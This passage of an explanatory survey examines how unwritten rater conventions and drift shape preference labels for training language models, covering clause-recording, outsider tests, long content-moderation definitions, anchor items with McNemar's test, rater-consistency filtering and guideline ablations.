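If no clause fits, the rater gives no label, and the developer learns that the guidelines have a gap. Under the usual method, the rater would have picked a label anyway. The rater who preferred the longer answer about Paris would have no written support for that preference unless the guidelines had a clause about useful context.

Hiding the labels is meant to stop raters from choosing a label first and then finding a clause to justify it. Preventing this would be harder with preference pairs, because a rater can easily tell which response a clause would favor. The table would also have to rank the clauses, since two clauses can favor different responses. But whoever wrote the table would then have to settle those conflicts openly, instead of leaving each rater to do so silently.

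Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simpler task, in which four raters used 12 guidelines to judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two raters used the usual method and two recorded clauses. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and multiplied it by 100. In the two batches, agreement on labels was 54 and 62 for the first pair and 46 and 58 for the second. The second pair's agreement on clauses was lower, at 29 and 39.

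Those two raters chose different clauses 115 times, and in 66 of these cases the clauses still led to the same label. An ordinary dataset would have recorded those 66 cases as agreements. The raters using the usual method said that they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have been applying rules they had already learned, but we can't tell from their labels. With only two raters per method, the exact figures don't mean much.

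The better record took more work: about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60.

Models also predict labels much better than the guideline clauses behind them, so a model that gives the right label has not necessarily learned the rule. Ruggeri and colleagues trained classifiers on two existing datasets that record both, one covering online terms of service and the other sexist social media comments. On terms of service, the classifier given the guideline text had F1 scores of 78 to 90 for whether a term was unfair, but 20 to 45 for which clause made it unfair. (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, on a scale up to 100.) On sexism, it scored 80 for the label and 23 for the clause. In its best run, it correctly flagged 788 sexist comments but matched 423 of them, or 54%, to the wrong clause. Small language models from 2024, working from instructions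 alone, did worse on both tasks.

### Giving the manual to outsiders

A researcher can also check what a manual leaves out by giving it to people who have never worked with the rater pool. In this outsider test, they label items that the pool has already labeled, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels.

Suppose members of a pool agree with each other on 90% of comparisons but with outside raters on only 70%. The pool may share a convention that isn't in the manual, or the outsiders may just need practice. Inexperienced raters tend to make scattered mistakes, so they should also disagree with each other. If the outsiders agree with each other 90% of the time and differ from the pool mainly by choosing shorter answers, a convention is more likely, though it could belong to either group. The test can't detect a convention that both groups share.

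The study in *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (Schneider, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) comes close to this test. Its 75-page manual explains how to classify prepositions and possessives into 50 categories, with more than 400 example sentences. Each word gets two labels, a role and a function, which is the meaning of the word itself. In "Vernon works at Grunnings", the role of "at" is to introduce an employer and its function is location.

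Five annotators labeled two chapters of *The Little Prince*, and the researchers compared their choices for 216 words. On average, pairs of annotators agreed on 74.4% of roles and 81.3% of functions. The table shows each annotator's average agreement with the other four.

| Annotator's part in the manual | Role | Function |
|---|---|---|
| A: led the project and was lead author | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| B: second most active developer | 74.4% | 78.5% |
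| C: joined in the later stages | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| D: joined at the very end, learned mainly from the manual | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| E: took no part, learned from the manual | 73.0% | 79.3% |

D agreed with the others slightly more than B did, although B had spent far longer developing the scheme. E was a little below average, but with 216 words, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. If the developers had relied heavily on unwritten rules, the newcomers, D and E, should have done clearly worse. People disagreed on about a quarter of the roles, and the developers disagreed about as often as the newcomers.

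This is good evidence that a manual can convey most of a complicated scheme, at least to expert readers. All five annotators co-wrote the paper and had advanced training in linguistics, and the team held three practice rounds before the final test. Even E, the least involved annotator, asked the developers about a few points and so may have received some unwritten advice. Raters judging whether an answer is "warm" would have neither that training nor such precise categories.

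### Definitions that run to hundreds of lines

Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested much longer definitions in content moderation in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. At the technology company Cisco, they wrote a separate document for each category of harmful content, with required elements, decision steps, exceptions and examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. AI models helped draft and revise the documents, while people decided what each category should cover.

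Six AI graders labeled real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the full document. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Agreement improved most on whether someone intended harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition and 0.4 with the full document, a 57-fold reduction. Other improvements were much smaller. Disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a change well within the margin of error.

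Some of the improvement in agreement may come from narrower categories. The long documents exclude fiction without a real target and hostility toward the AI, for example, so graders can dismiss more conversations. Two graders who flag almost nothing will agree almost all the time, and the full document left as few as 16 positive cases of harassment in the sample.

Berlin and Swanda also gave the full documents to human raters and compared three of them with three AI graders on 392 test items from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. When judging whether someone intended a non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 30.1% of items, compared with 8.4% for the AI graders. The gap was small for harassment (4.3% and 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%). No human raters worked from the short definitions, so the study can't show whether the extra length made people more or less consistent.

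The comparison also works as an outsider test, because the AI graders had the document but no contact with the human raters. The human and AI majorities disagreed about intent in 91 cases, and Berlin and Swanda examined them all. They found that the human raters often put an item in one category and didn't consider others that also applied, although each document called for a separate decision. The raters also flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the decision steps. Berlin and Swanda regard these as failures to follow the text. Since most of the raters made the same choices, those choices may also have been unwritten conventions.

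### Whether longer guidelines remove discretion or move it

Some discretion moves from raters to the people who write the guidelines. When Berlin and Swanda combined Cisco's public definition of harassment, its reviewers' workbook and an existing AI prompt, the three sources conflicted on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counted. The team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. The ruling is still a judgment, but a researcher can now find it in a document, change it and see whether the labels change.

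Raters also have to decide which clause to apply when more than one fits. With the full documents, the three leading AI graders still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that in most, the graders had cited different provisions that were all in the documents. For example, a rule about the presence of slurs could conflict with an exception for educational material. Human reviewers could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The documents included a setting for how cautious a grader should be, but graders also interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently.

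Buyl and colleagues had expected something similar. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs uncovered but probably creates more conflicts. Narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but can leave more pairs uncovered. Razeghi goes further and argues that no list of rules can remove the need for judgment, because someone must still decide which rule takes priority in a particular case.

The gap can at least be made smaller. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods from law: rewriting ambiguous rules, and telling AI graders how to interpret existing ones. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, each method made a panel of graders significantly more consistent. He and colleagues also point out that vague rules can be useful because they adapt to unforeseen situations, while precise ones may not. Courts can overturn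 a bad reading of a vague law, but AI training has no comparable safeguard.

Berlin and Swanda argue that human raters can't keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. This fits with reports from Ruggeri and colleagues' raters, who said they consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences, and with the complaint about 140-page guidelines in driving data. A longer document could therefore settle more cases on paper while raters choose more of the actual labels by habit. Only experiments that vary the instructions for the same raters can test this properly.

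AI graders can reread the whole document for every item, so its length is less of a problem for them, although the smallest model in the Cisco study often skipped the exceptions. But AI graders may also agree with each other because they were trained similarly. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies to reduce this risk, and acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share biases.

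## Measuring drift in how raters apply the same rules

Annotation drift occurs when labels change while the guidelines stay the same. For example, the same kind of item might get one label in January and a different one in June. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

Drift also helps with tracing, because if the labels for the same items changed while the written rules stayed the same, the rules can't explain the difference. But several kinds of change produce the same trend in a dataset, and only some of them are evidence of an unwritten convention.

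### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a pool compares answers to borderline requests, and one answer in each pair refuses. Raters choose the refusal in 45% of pairs in January and 60% in June. Four things could have happened:

| What changed | How to recognize it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's standards | That rater labels old items differently, while colleagues don't | A personal quirk, unless many raters move the same way |
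| Fatigue | Labels change during a session and recover after a break | Mostly noise, unless tired raters share a shortcut |
| Turnover in the pool | Raters who stayed label as before, but newcomers differ from those who left | The rules left room, and at least one group may have had its own convention |
| Revised guidelines | Labels change soon after the new version, mainly where the new clause applies | A written rule |

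Turnover alone can produce the whole trend, even if no rater's judgments change. If the original raters choose refusals 45% of the time, newcomers choose them 75% of the time, and newcomers replace half the pool, the average rises from 45% to 60%. Since both groups had the same guidelines, the difference must come from something else, such as hiring or training.

The timing of a revision matters too. If refusals started to rise in March and the developer added a clause favoring them in May, the raters' habit came first and the clause may only have recorded it. In the Novelties project, raters likewise marked the names of languages before the guidelines required it.

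The items can also change. A new response generator might write better refusals, and raters with stable standards would then choose them more often. A developer has to show raters the same items again to rule this out.

### Anchor items and hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that a rater has already labeled and sees again without being told. Anchor items are a fixed set that the developer gives to the rater pool, including new raters, in every period. Repeats show whether a rater's labeling has changed, and anchors also show whether new raters label differently from the people they replaced. Neither needs a correct answer prepared in advance, unlike the test items that Tseng and colleagues recommend.

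The main risk of giving raters the same items again is that a rater who recognizes an item may just repeat the old label, which would hide the drift. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether raters have stable preferences at all, suggests repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to the original $5,000 cost. It recommends at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but that is only enough to identify very erratic raters. If a rater gives the same label on 80% of repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 20 repeats, and about 9 with 80.

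Suppose ten raters label 200 anchor pairs in January, 20 pairs each, and label the same pairs again in June. The refusing answer wins 90 pairs in January and 120 in June. Between the two rounds, 40 pairs changed toward refusal, 10 changed away from it, and the other 150 kept their labels, for a net rise of 30.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed. If b pairs changed in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

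(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18.

If changes in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 18 about twice in 100,000 tries, so the shift is systematic. With 25 changes each way, the statistic would be 0, and the changes would look like noise. The test needs a fairly large set of anchors. With 40 pairs and the same proportions, 8 changes toward refusal and 2 away would give a statistic of only 3.6.

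The developer still has to find out which raters changed. No single rater could have caused 40 changes, since each labeled only 20 pairs. If most of the ten changed about four labels toward refusal and one away, the raters shifted as a group. The raters are the same, so turnover can't explain the shift. The developer can check the other explanations against the guidelines' version history and the time of day when people worked. If neither explains the shift, a new or stronger unwritten convention is the most likely explanation.

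It also helps to include both anchor pairs that a written clause settles and anchor pairs that the guidelines leave open. Drift on the open pairs suggests that raters are using their discretion differently. If ratings drift on the settled pairs, it means raters are following the text less closely, or more closely if they had been ignoring it.

### Agreement can hide a shift

Many projects track agreement between raters over time, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa can also compare a pool's labels with its own earlier ones. In the refusal example, the January and June labels match on 75% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 49%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51. Balanced changes would give almost the same result:

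| | Systematic shift | Balanced changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes toward refusal | 40 | 25 |
| Changes away from refusal | 10 | 25 |
| Refusals chosen in June | 120 | 90 |
| Kappa, January against June | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| McNemar's statistic | 18 | 0 |

Kappa measures how much the labels changed but gives little information about the direction. Agreement between raters in the same month is even less useful, because if all the raters become more favorable to refusals at the same pace, they can agree as well in June as they did in January.

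Falling agreement shows that something is changing, but the cause can be hard to identify. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the labeling of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students who were native speakers labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

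Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The students' written rule was to label factual statements about bad events as neutral and explicitly evaluative language as negative. They still had to use their own judgment for ironic and indirect tweets.

The researchers also measured runs, which are unbroken sequences of the same label. Long runs can be a sign that a rater has stopped reading. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the three students. But with the final dataset's mix of labels, a careful rater who saw the tweets in random order would average about 1.6 by chance. Runs would also get longer, even with full attention, if a batch contained more neutral tweets or if a rater started to call more tweets neutral.

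For preference pairs, runs of the same choice are more informative if the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left. A rater who then chooses the left answer 15 times in a row is probably not reading the answers.

Agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time share a context and similar energy levels, and that coursework later spread the students' work over more days. They found no link between labeling speed and agreement.

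The 0.98 may also reflect conversation between the students. The three labeled hundreds of the same tweets within a minute of each other, so they may well have been sitting together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. If they did, the early figures overstate how well the written rule worked on its own. Later batches were also more spread out, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time apart from the effect of weeks on the job. It compared the students with each other and not with their own earlier labels, so it doesn't show whether their standards changed or their attention lapsed.

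### Drift within a session and between sessions

CIFAR-10H is a set of human labels for small photographs of ten kinds of objects, such as cats and trucks. Each of 2,571 online workers labeled 200 images in one sitting, with 10 attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compares each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

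These 18 workers are only 0.7% of the total, on a task where average accuracy was 94.9%. Chance alone would probably produce one or two such drops among workers of average accuracy, so most of the 18 drops are likely real. Some workers were close to guessing for most of the session. Others changed partway through. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, while another dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100–120 and then recovered. A single score for the whole session would not show that recovery, and filtering by attention checks would miss half of these workers.

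Fatigue can push raters' errors in one direction. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If raters of chatbot answers also became more suspicious during a shift, a dataset labeled mostly late in the day would favor refusals. Developers could check for this by recording the time of each label.

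Most preference pairs have no correct answer, so researchers can't look for a fall in accuracy as they can with images of cats and trucks. They have to get raters to label some items twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) used this method to study the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of its authors marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as legitimate, annoying or unsure. The only instruction for "annoying" was to go by their own reaction. Each also relabeled 80 items without knowing which ones were repeats.

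One rater gave the same label as before on 61 of the 80 items, and the other did on 67. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it. The second changed two to it and none from it. An exact version of McNemar's test, which suits small numbers, showed no systematic shift for either rater. With so few changes, only a very lopsided result, such as six to none, would have been significant.

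The repeats also missed a possible shift in the second person's standards. That person marked 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Each repeat appeared in the same batch as the original, so the repeats could not detect a change between batches. Similarly, a project that repeats items only within a day or a week cannot use them to detect changes from one day or week to the next.

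Drift can also occur because how common a category is can affect how readily people apply it. To account for this possible cause, Zamaraeva and colleagues included in the second batch some phrases from 2019, which rarely annoyed anyone. Similarly, in preference work, raters may start to penalize faults they used to overlook if a chatbot improves until bad answers are rare.

### When the guidelines change along with the labels

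*PrionNER* is a collection of medical abstracts about prion diseases, in which two raters marked symptoms, tests, body parts and other terms. Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) published a log of seven ways in which early labeling differed from the final rules. At first, the raters didn't mark "brain" as an anatomical location or "died" and "death" as complications, but later they did. For statistics, they had often marked a whole phrase such as "sensitivity of 61%", but the final rule was to mark only the number.

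A log like this is rare, and it is useful because it lists exactly which labels to recheck. But its column for the old way of working is headed "First Guideline / Early Practice", so, as in the Novelties project, it isn't clear whether the raters were following an earlier rule or a habit of their own.

The early labels might have helped to settle this, but the project didn't keep each rater's labels separately. The two raters labeled 70 abstracts independently, resolved their differences and then applied those decisions to the 247 training abstracts. This made the dataset more consistent but erased the evidence of drift, so Dao and colleagues could not formally compare the two raters' habits in the training set. Saving a copy of the labels and guidelines before each revision would avoid the problem with almost no extra work.

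### Whether there is a stable preference to measure

Raters can drift only if they had a standard to drift from, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels don't reflect one. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the answers, that the labeling task captures them, and that combining many labels cancels out the errors. Researchers have mostly questioned how to combine the labels. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that when people are asked some political questions again months later, their new answers are nearly unrelated to their earlier ones.

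The paper sorts labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater misreading it. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings.

In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so the share of non-attitudes among them (57%) can't be applied to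 all labels.

It is unclear how common the inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports differences of 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar exchanges, but an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports them in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs.

The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person scored two requests about how to reverse-engineer an app at 93 and 12. A single researcher decided which prompts meant the same thing.

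One objection is that ordinary preference models already allow for this inconsistency, since the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the weak preference of someone who chooses an answer 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that it fails if the person has no preference or responds to surface wording that a model shouldn't learn. They also reject the objection that the raters weren't paying attention, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

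The argument is strongest for value-laden or trivial items. The researchers think people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Both datasets also use scores, and a score can move by 20 points without reversing a choice between two answers.

Non-attitudes matter for tracing because a rater with no preference still has to choose, and may fall back on a convention such as picking the longer answer. Repeating the same comparisons would not flag that convention as a problem, since raters who always pick the longer answer are consistent. The paper similarly notes that people who read "helpful" as "informative" can pass every consistency test even though their ratings measure something the developer didn't intend.

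### What filtering out inconsistent raters does

The paper's most striking figure is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The analysis used PluriHarms. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

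inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scores prompts on the same theme alike. The researchers split the raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters, either from everyone or from only one half, and checked whether most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half.

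It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. The 17 changes alone would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while all 28 together would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure combines both counts, the effect of removing inconsistent raters is smaller than 18.6%. Using only a random half of the raters would probably also change the verdict on a few prompts with scores near 50, so some of the 17 changes may be unrelated to consistency.

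Unlike hidden repeats, the ratio also counts real differences between prompts as inconsistency. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who scores them 10 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them.

More consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases judgments in one direction rather than just adding noise. But if the less consistent half includes people with a milder and equally reasonable view of harm, the filter removes their standard along with the errors. A chatbot trained on the filtered labels might then refuse more often, even though no guideline asked for it and no rater changed how they judge harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. A developer who filters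 raters should therefore keep the unfiltered labels and compare the two sets.

### The missing studies of chatbot raters

No public study appears to follow the raters behind a major language model over months. Companies may have such records, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used public preference datasets rarely contain two labels from the same person for the same item.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who share stressful conditions, such as heavy workloads or disturbing material, might change their preferences in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 80% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the soothing answer wins 62% of the time. As with any shared habit, more labels from the same pool would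 not correct this.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less is known about those who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually leave out their workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Without rater identities, an outsider can see that labels changed but can't tell whether the raters were replaced or changed their minds.

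The smaller studies show that a person's labeling can change within an hour, that agreement can collapse in ten weeks despite a written rule, and that researchers can detect such changes with ordinary records. They can't show how fast preference labels drift in a pool of thousands, where reviewers correct the work and employers dismiss people. They also can't show whether raters in such a pool drift together, which matters most for finding a convention. The Setswana project had three raters and the study of "rather than" had two, while the thousands of CIFAR-10H workers each took part in a single session. A developer could start to answer both questions by giving raters who are still in its pool a few hundred pairs they labeled a year ago.

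## Changing the guidelines while keeping the raters fixed

In a guideline ablation, a researcher removes or changes part of the guidelines, holds everything else fixed, and compares the resulting labels or the models trained on them. This differs from studies of drift, which follow labels that change while the written rules stay the same. If the researcher also varies the rater pool, the ablation can uncover an unwritten convention.

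### Two guidelines and two pools

Imagine a chatbot that hedges too much, adding "I may be wrong about this" even to simple answers. The developer's guidelines contain a clause that favors answers admitting uncertainty, but the raters may also just like modest answers. To find out, the developer writes a second version of the guidelines without the clause and gives each version to raters from two pools, A and B. Everyone compares the same pairs, each with one hedged answer and one plain one. In invented numbers, the hedged answer wins this often:

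| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines with the clause | 80% | 71% |
| Guidelines without the clause | 62% | 50% |

The clause adds 18 points in pool A and 21 in pool B, or 19.5 on average. Using pool A instead of pool B adds 9 points with the clause and 12 without it, or 10.5 on average. Without the clause, raters in pool B choose the hedged answer 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Raters in pool A choose it 62% of the time, and the extra 12 points may reflect an unwritten convention.

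Unwritten conventions are only a candidate explanation for a preference for hedging that remains after the clause on hedging is removed, because other things could produce it. A few raters who strongly prefer hedging could raise the pool's average, so the developer should check how many raters lean that way. Another clause, such as one about honesty, might imply that hedging is good. The hedged answers might also be slightly better, and pool B's dislike of hedging might hide the difference. The test works best on pairs that the remaining clauses leave open. Measures of rater discretion can help find these pairs.

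The clause has about the same effect in both pools when measured by the Bradley-Terry formula, where an answer's lead is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses. With the clause, the lead is 1.39 in pool A and 0.90 in the other pool. Without it, the leads are 0.49 and 0. The clause therefore adds about 0.90 in both pools, and pool A's habit adds about 0.49 under both guidelines, so in this example the two effects add together. The clause seems to matter a little less in pool A only because the results are given as percentages.

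The developer then trains a separate model on the labels from each cell of the table, with the same starting model and procedure. If the starting model hedges 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the formula for the best solution in reinforcement learning predicts this much hedging:

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels made with the clause | 80% | 60% |
| Trained on labels made without the clause | 40% | 20% |

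Deleting the clause would cut hedging by 40 points in either pool. Pool A's habit adds 12 points of hedging to the labels, and it would double the hedging of a model trained without the clause. Real training won't match the formula this closely, so the developer has to train the models and measure how often they hedge.

The margin of error depends on the number of raters as well as the number of labels. With 1,000 independent comparisons in a cell, the margin around 62% is about 3 points either way. But one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. If they correlate at just 0.05, the margin grows to about 5.6 points with 20 raters who label 50 pairs each, and to about 10 points with five raters who label 200 each, which the 12-point convention would barely exceed.

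### Why the test needs fresh raters

Having the same people label with the clause and then without it keeps the raters fixed, but raters can't unlearn a clause they have read. Some of the clause's effect therefore carries over and is mistaken for the effect of an unwritten convention. Suppose pool A's raters keep half of the clause's effect after the developer deletes it. They would choose the hedged answer 71% of the time instead of 62%. The clause would then seem to add only 9 points instead of 18, and the convention would seem to add 21 instead of 12.

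A developer can avoid carry-over by recruiting new raters in the usual way and randomly assigning each to one version of the guidelines. The two groups will be alike on average, although no rater works under both versions. Alternatively, the same raters can label first without the clause and later with it, but the clause's effect is then hard to separate from any practice or drift in between.

Another drawback of using fresh raters is that they haven't yet picked up the conventions that spread through reviewers' corrections and chat channels. To test for such a convention, a developer would have to let both groups work for several weeks, with separate reviewers and channels, before comparing them.

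Possible carry-over complicates an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models. Raters labeled three separate sets of preference pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw AI-written notes, which included annotation guidelines and described the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer needed. For the last, they could also use search engines and leading language models. The notes improved the reward model's score by 1.1 points, and the full procedure improved it by 3.2.

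Using new pairs each time kept raters from repeating remembered labels. But the same people worked under all three conditions, so anyone who had already seen the guidelines could apply them to pairs that came without any. That would make the notes look less useful than they were. The 1.1 points are also hard to interpret because the three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began, and because the notes contained much more than guidelines.

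### Removing rules, details and examples

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an ablation without this problem. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

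| | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

By Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, the people with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and both groups tended to be split on the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction fall back on their own views. Those views differed so much that the group with the short definition doesn't seem to have shared a strong convention about hate speech.

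The two measures of agreement also imply that each group used its more common label for roughly four posts in five. The detailed guidelines probably had more effect on which posts people flagged than on how many they flagged. An ablation that compares only overall rates, as the invented hedging example does, could miss such a change.

Longer guidelines differ from short ones in many ways at once. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, changed a few specific details. They randomly assigned 307 people to three versions of the instructions for judging whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free:

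- Clear rules: the entrance must have no steps, a doorstep of up to 2 centimeters is acceptable, and a ramp must have a handrail.
- Incomplete rules: the entrance must have no steps, a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary, and a ramp must be easy and safe to use.
- A vague standard: the entrance must be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".

Accuracy was 85.6% with the clear rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. The details about doorsteps and handrails therefore account for most of the 10.7-point gap between the clear rules and the standard. A possible £3 bonus for accurate work, on top of £4.50 in base pay, had a much smaller effect, with average accuracy of 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it.

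Accuracy here means agreement with an answer key that one of the researchers wrote by applying the clear rules. Under those rules, a ramp without a handrail counts as a barrier, but a wheelchair user might manage it without help. A rater who marked it as accessible under the vague standard could have applied that standard correctly and still been scored as wrong. The accuracy gap is therefore good evidence that these rules changed the labels, but weak evidence that clear rules lead to better judgments.

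Guidelines can also influence raters through their examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and other test items that crowdworkers wrote. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. In a typical dataset, 72.7% of the examples followed a single word pattern, as did 60.5% of the items workers wrote. For a set of questions about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and 87.6% of the collected questions used that phrase.

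This might just be the natural way to ask about duration, so the researchers removed the examples. They had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks:

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" in questions about duration | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" in questions about who or what a text refers to | 32% | 8% |

The examples seem to account for 30 of the 68 points in the first row. The other 38 may come from ordinary English or from habits the students shared. With ten participants, these are rough figures.

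A pattern can come from the written guidelines even if no rule asks for it. No instruction told the workers to write "how long", but the pattern was in the document they received. A researcher who checks only the rules would mistake it for the workers' own convention. Examples of good chatbot answers could have the same effect if they all happen to be long, although choosing between answers is a different task from writing questions.

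Parmar and colleagues also showed that such patterns can affect models. They trained language models only on items that followed the pattern in the examples. A smaller model scored 55.9 on average on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. The gap was smaller for a larger model, which scored 54.5 and 50. They didn't train models on the students' questions, so this tested the effect of the pattern, not of the ablation.

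### Changing only the form of the question

Labels can change even if the written rules don't. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
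|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A developer who deletes a clause from the guidelines and also moves both questions onto one screen could easily mistake the effect of the new layout for the effect of deleting the clause. An ablation therefore has to keep the layout fixed too.

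Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older language model. For offensive language, the classifier trained on labels from the one-screen layout agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, so the layout apparently affected what the models learned. For hate speech, the five classifiers agreed with each other more (0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels they were trained on did (0.48 to 0.60), so training probably averaged out some of the noise in the raters' labels.

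The classifiers did no better on new labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. This suggests that the layouts affected how readily people flagged a tweet more than they affected what people considered hateful. The study had only one group of people per layout, so it can't show how much two groups with the same layout would have differed.

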